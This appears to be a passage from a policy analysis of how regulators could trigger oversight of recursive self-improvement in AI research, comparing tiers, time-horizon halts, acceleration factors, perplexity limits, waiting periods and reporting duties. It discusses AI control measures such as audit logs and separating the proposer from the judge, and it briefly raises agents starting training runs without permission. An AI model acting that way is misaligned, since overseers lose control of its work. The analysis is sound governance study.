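The law often uses vague terms. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers have to take reasonable care. American merger law forbids acquisitions that may "substantially" lessen competition. The Sherman Act makes it a crime to restrain trade, and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this was too vague. Nobody has found an exact boundary for any of these terms, yet companies routinely plan around them.

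They can do so because institutions have made the terms more precise. Competition agencies publish guidelines that say, for example, how concentrated a market can become before a merger raises concern. Companies must notify the agencies of large mergers in advance, so the agencies can object before the deal closes. Courts have also decided many cases that a company can compare with its own situation.

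A regulator could do much the same for an acceleration threshold. It could specify the benchmark index, the baseline period and the method of analysis, and require the company to show that it was below the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would then matter no more than the difference between driving at 69 and 71 miles an hour. In the Hugging Face case, an adjudicator could have decided what "all severity levels" meant and applied the same meaning to the next model. There was no adjudicator, so OpenAI and its critics each kept their own interpretation.

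Precise rules have a weakness too, because a company can stay just below a threshold while still doing what lawmakers meant to prevent. So anyone who objects to regulating recursive self-improvement because the concept is vague has to explain why the usual remedies for vagueness would fail here.

### Can the law learn fast enough?

The best answer to that challenge is that crossings may be too rare and too fast for disputes to settle where the boundary lies. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make most sense for situations that arise often. A rare event such as RSI would therefore seem to call for a standard. But if nobody settles what the standard means until a dispute arises, the developer may have trained several more models before getting an answer.

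Precedent develops through repeated cases, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to generate them. Even repetition may not help. Between 2007 and 2011 the Supreme Court decided four cases about a clause in a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) it struck the clause down as too vague. Its main objection was that judges had to imagine an "ordinary" version of each crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. It did not object to risk standards in general. Constitutional limits on criminal sentences are much stricter than those on business regulation, but an acceleration test has a similar weakness, because it compares a laboratory's progress with the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

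There are still ways to learn before the first crossing. Regulators can issue guidance on hypothetical cases, and if a developer has to report its pace every few months, each report is a chance to settle a disagreement about method. Anthropic was near its threshold for at least four months in 2026, long enough for METR to do an eleven-week study inside the company, so adjudication was feasible at that speed. During such a study, a laboratory makes 22 weeks' worth of progress at twice the old pace and more than a year's worth at five times the old pace. The same process would then give an answer much later relative to the laboratory's progress.

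### False alarms and late ones

When the evidence is unclear, a regulator has to decide which mistake would be worse. At a 40% chance of a crossing, imposing the duty is the better choice if a late alarm would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false one, because 0.4 × 1.5 equals 0.6 × 1. At 56%, it is the better choice even if a late alarm would do slightly less harm than a false one. If only the AI-caused part of the acceleration counts, total acceleration has to reach 2.25, and the same log-normal calculation gives a chance of about 20%. A late alarm would then have to do at least four times as much harm as a false one to justify imposing the duty.

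By the same reasoning, a rule that uses the best estimate treats a late alarm and a false alarm as about equally bad. A rule that keeps the duty in force until the chance of a crossing falls to 2.5% treats a late alarm as 39 times as bad as a false one. Such a rule would produce many false alarms. Given the uncertainty in the example, a company could rule out a doubling only if its estimate were about 1.4 or lower, and METR's estimate was already 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

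The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the alarm triggers. An unnecessary outside review takes up staff time and carries some risk of leaking secrets. An unnecessary halt could delay work by months and let less careful competitors move ahead. If that happened repeatedly, companies would press for a weaker rule, and officials might start to ignore the alarm.

The harm from a late alarm is harder to estimate. Most late alarms may do no harm, and METR rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low. But if an acceleration continues unnoticed, the company may use a model to build its successor before anyone has checked either model, and a later halt cannot undo that. A 40% chance is easily enough to justify an outside review. To justify an open-ended halt on the same evidence, a regulator would have to show that the expected harm from waiting was at least one and a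 half times the harm from stopping.

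## What could a regulator use as a trigger instead?

A rule can guard against RSI without using the term. Proposals from 2026 would impose duties based on who does the research, what a model can do, how fast models improve, or how recently a company trained its newest model. A good trigger should be clear, take effect in time, be verifiable by outsiders and be hard to game. The duty it imposes should be proportionate to the evidence.

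A trigger should be proportionate to the response it sets off, because the possible responses to RSI differ so much in the burden they impose. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and the Future of Life Institute began a project on governing RSI. IST (2026) sees no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It expects RSI to build up through many improvements in models and the tools around them rather than a single breakthrough. If so, a single trigger for all three responses would probably come too late for monitoring or too early for a pause.

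### Tiers by loop closure

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article from IST's project, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which "configurations" need stronger safeguards. Classifying configurations makes sense because the same model can suggest a line of code in one part of a laboratory and run a series of experiments in another.

A scheme published in China in July sorts AI research in this way. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI starts to build itself", is an essay from the *Economic Observer* newspaper and has no official standing. It objects that OpenAI and Anthropic start from a model's capabilities and catastrophic risks and never break the loop into parts. Its five tiers do:

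| Tier | What AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed target | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Restrict its resources and permissions, and accept outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Get a special licence and accept continuous auditing |
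| 5 | Achieves full RSI | Never develop it unsupervised, and submit every experiment to joint international assessment |

In full RSI, a system finds its own weaknesses, proposes and makes changes, evaluates the result independently, and repeats the process with less and less human help. The essay concludes that no public case meets this standard. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, relies on a scoring function that people write, so it would probably belong in tier 2. HyperAgents, from researchers at Meta, can rewrite the agent that does the rewriting but doesn't retrain the underlying model, so it looks more like tier 3.

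The boundary between tiers 3 and 4, which determines whether a developer needs a licence, is the hardest to apply. In August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every human workday, or about three-quarters of all working time. They were doing most of the research if it is measured by hours, but very little if it is measured by who made the plans. A regulator would have to choose a measure and publish it, and companies would then have a reason to arrange their work around it.

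The essay also proposes four "gates", and one of them avoids this problem. It would stop any single system from controlling all the steps of the loop, so the system that proposes a change could not also judge it. An inspector could check this from access permissions and logs, without estimating how much of the research AI does. The rule would still have to define what counts as a single system. At Anthropic, one copy of Claude writes code and another reviews it. If two copies count as separate systems, the company would already comply, although both copies may have the same blind spots.

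The other gates limit what AI may change, what resources it can use and what it can deploy without human approval. Developers would also have to keep logs that nobody can alter and carry liability insurance that matches their tier. Their insurers would then have a financial reason to question a classification that suits the developer.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

Critics of OpenAI's Critical level proposed a much simpler trigger in May 2026. A developer would halt when an independent body judged that one of its models had reached a time horizon of two months at a 50% success rate. They chose two months because a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper accepted by a leading machine learning conference. They conceded that the exact figure was somewhat arbitrary, but thought it more important to commit to something concrete in advance.

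This is clearer than "superhuman research scientist", but nobody can yet measure it well. Two months is about 330 hours of work. Timing one person on each of just 20 such tasks would take 40 months of skilled labour. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was also wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours, or more than three and a half doublings. At the critics' rate of one doubling every three and a half months, an equally wide interval near the two-month line would leave about a year's uncertainty about when a model had crossed it.

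A long time horizon on software tasks also doesn't show that AI can choose what to research, so the halt could come before the danger it is meant to prevent. It could come too late if AI speeds up research mainly through narrow skills, such as making training code more efficient. The proposal also goes from no duty to the most expensive one. A regulator could make this more gradual by requiring an outside review at two weeks. Going from two weeks to two months takes two doublings, so at the same rate the review would come about seven months before the halt.

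### An acceleration factor with a margin

A regulator could keep Anthropic's idea of a doubled pace but act before the estimated speedup reaches a factor of 2. An outside assessor with access to unreleased models and to records of staff and compute would calculate the factor, using an index, a baseline and a method that the regulator had fixed. The choice of index matters. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) points out that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested its Mythos models had begun a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August.

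The margin has to cover both the error in an estimate and the time an assessment takes. Suppose estimates are as uncertain as METR's figure for Anthropic, and their errors follow the same log-normal curve. An estimate of 1.5 would then leave about a 7% chance that the true factor is above 2. Suppose also that the factor is rising by 0.1 a month and an assessment takes eleven weeks, as METR's did. The factor would rise by about 0.25 in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at about 1.25 instead of 1.5.

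A threshold of 1.25 would already have triggered the duty, since even METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes models from all developers, is above it. That is acceptable if the duty is a fuller study by the assessor, but hard to defend if it is a halt. With a margin this wide, a series of steps works best, such as more measurement at 1.25 and limits on research agents at 1.5 or 2.

This trigger is harder to game than the one in Anthropic's own policy, because a company no longer chooses its own baseline. The company could still withhold its best model from testing, or tune its models to the index early on so that later progress looked slower. The assessor would need enough access to detect either tactic.

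### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting how well models predict text. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token by giving each possible token a probability. If it gave the correct token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Its average loss over a text it has not seen in training is its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

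OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German explainer, lists GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of 2.7. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68, which is a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

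Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws, because it also falls when a developer finds better algorithms. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who made this point in a personal capacity. Developers can also track the loss during a training run, so they don't have to wait for a finished model to fail a test.

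Loss per token can't be compared directly between laboratories, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 250. One divides it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 1 per token. The other uses 400 tokens and has a loss of 0.625. A rule against going below 0.68 per token would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim (2026) warned in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that such a limit would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since its models use many more tokens per word. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this was easy. The arithmetic is easy, since both models in the example have a loss of 0.25 per character, but companies would also have to agree on the test text.

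A more serious weakness is that perplexity does not capture the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason, write code and complete tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites published data showing that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress made in that period.

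In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the overall trend, with an interval of 35% to 75%. A limit could therefore roughly halve the pace at best. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to closed models, especially once companies put all their effort into the second stage. If it did apply, Anthropic's recent gain of 29 points a year would fall to about 15, its rate before the acceleration.

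### Kaplan's reply and the problem of unused progress

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

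If algorithmic efficiency triples during a year-long cap, the first model after the cap can get three times as much from the same chips. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project call this an overhang. A thief could also steal the unused methods and apply them at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would therefore limit progress in pretraining algorithms too. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone, and that these could then build smarter AI despite the cap.

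Larsen and colleagues also show how a company could cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet could be extremely capable otherwise. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues think the limit needs an adjudicator, and Pachocki doesn't name one. They still support the proposal because even a temporary slowdown would provide extra time and companies could improve a flawed standard later, but they prefer other ways of slowing AI down.

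Nobody knows where to set the limit, either. Text is partly unpredictable, so a model's loss can't fall below some minimum. That minimum is unknown, so a fall of 0.01 may mean much more at one point on the scale than at another. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Although perplexity is a good way to compare the progress of successive models, it is therefore a poor way to decide when they become dangerous.

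### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting what a company does with a new model. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The full promise, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), describes the wait as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

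The end of a training run is much easier to identify than a doubling of the pace of research. The better a new model is at research than the last one, the more the company loses by waiting, and it loses almost nothing if the model is hardly better. A fixed wait also takes up a larger share of the development cycle as the cycle gets shorter. Fourteen days is 8% of a six-month cycle but half of a four-week one.

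Companies could weaken the rule through its definitions. Training now has several stages, so a company could use a partly trained copy before the period set by the rule begins. It could also describe capabilities research as safety research, and many projects are both. An inspector with logs of which model was used on which project could catch some of this, but Anthropic's voluntary version does not depend on outside checks.

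A short wait also has a small effect. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimated an even shorter total delay, 37 days, and they conclude that even 60-day waits would provide much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international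 slowdown.

The short delays that Gould and Bostock found are evidence against the length of Anthropic's wait more than against waiting itself. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, ranks waits before deployment second among ways to slow AI, behind caps on compute. He argues that a rule should restrict AI research itself, because limits on finished models let better methods accumulate.

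### Duties without a threshold

Some duties can apply all the time. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues, in a blueprint for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found "pacing" too vague to act on. They begin their 23 recommendations by proposing that companies publish what they know about trends and risks in the automation of AI research, and that Congress require them to disclose how they manage those risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

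A reporting duty can use the loosest definition of RSI, which is far too broad for a trigger. CSET, for example, counts "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D" as automation. If Congress imposed the duty only on the largest developers, it would not have to decide whether their automation had gone too far. The reports could cover the share of compute that goes to research agents, what those agents may do without approval, and how much of the work people still review. A company could hide bad news in a long document or change its method between reports, so a regulator would need to prescribe the format and check samples of the data.

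Embedded evaluators could do that checking. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants in law, including evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. They could see unreleased models and the informal evidence that never reaches a report. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share its view of the risks. METR's experience also shows that an evaluator can learn a great deal and still be unable to publish it. A law would have to guarantee that at least the regulator sees the unredacted findings.

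Incident reports cost less but arrive after something has gone wrong. They work best for events that are easy to recognise, such as an agent starting a training run without permission. A laboratory whose research doubled in speed without an incident would have nothing to report.

Fist and colleagues would add thresholds later, after experts had identified which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff to new applications, safety research or making society more resilient. IFP argues that concrete thresholds could help opponents reach a compromise, since much of their disagreement is about how far automation can go. Someone who thinks automation will never reach a given threshold gives up little by agreeing to act there. The blueprint doesn't say where the thresholds should be. To help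 set and check them, it recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a consortium with industry to develop technology for verifying how companies use AI hardware.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Clear | Timely | Checkable | Hard to game | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by loop closure | Not between tiers 3 and 4 | Yes | With logs and permissions | Partly | Yes |
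| Halt at a two-month horizon | Once the tasks are fixed | Uncertain by about a year | If unreleased models are included | Partly | No |
| Acceleration factor with a margin | Once the method is fixed | With a wide margin | With inside access | Partly | If the first step is cheap |
| Perplexity limit | Once the text and unit are fixed | Yes | With technical auditors | No | Unclear |
| Wait before internal use | Mostly | Yes | With usage logs | Partly | Yes |
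| Regular reports and embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes, if evaluators see the data | Partly | Yes |
| Incident reports | For recognisable events | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The wait and the regular reports are the best options, but neither could stop a dangerous acceleration alone. The designs that could stop one need either a measurement that nobody can yet make precisely or a threshold that nobody knows where to set.

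Most of these designs leave RSI out of the trigger and keep it as the reason for acting. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", and discusses loss as one way to help. Amodei calls the wait a step towards a speed limit "to prevent full RSI", but the rule refers only to a model, a number of days and a kind of research. The two-month halt replaces OpenAI's line for self-improvement, and the acceleration factor measures an effect that matters mainly because it might reinforce itself. Only the Chinese scheme includes RSI in the rule, as its top tier.

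Pachocki's proposal depends less on recursive self-improvement. He wants a measure of general intelligence that works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", so a model that people built without any automation would face the same limit. Lorica reports that Pachocki also expects AI to contribute to breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. That makes the limit more urgent but is not the only justification for it.

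Someone who expects the feedback to stay weak could still support the reporting duties, because officials need to know what AI companies are doing in any case. IFP required its recommendations to have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. The same person would see little point in a 60-day wait, but would also expect it to do little harm, since researchers lose little by waiting for a new model that barely speeds up their work.
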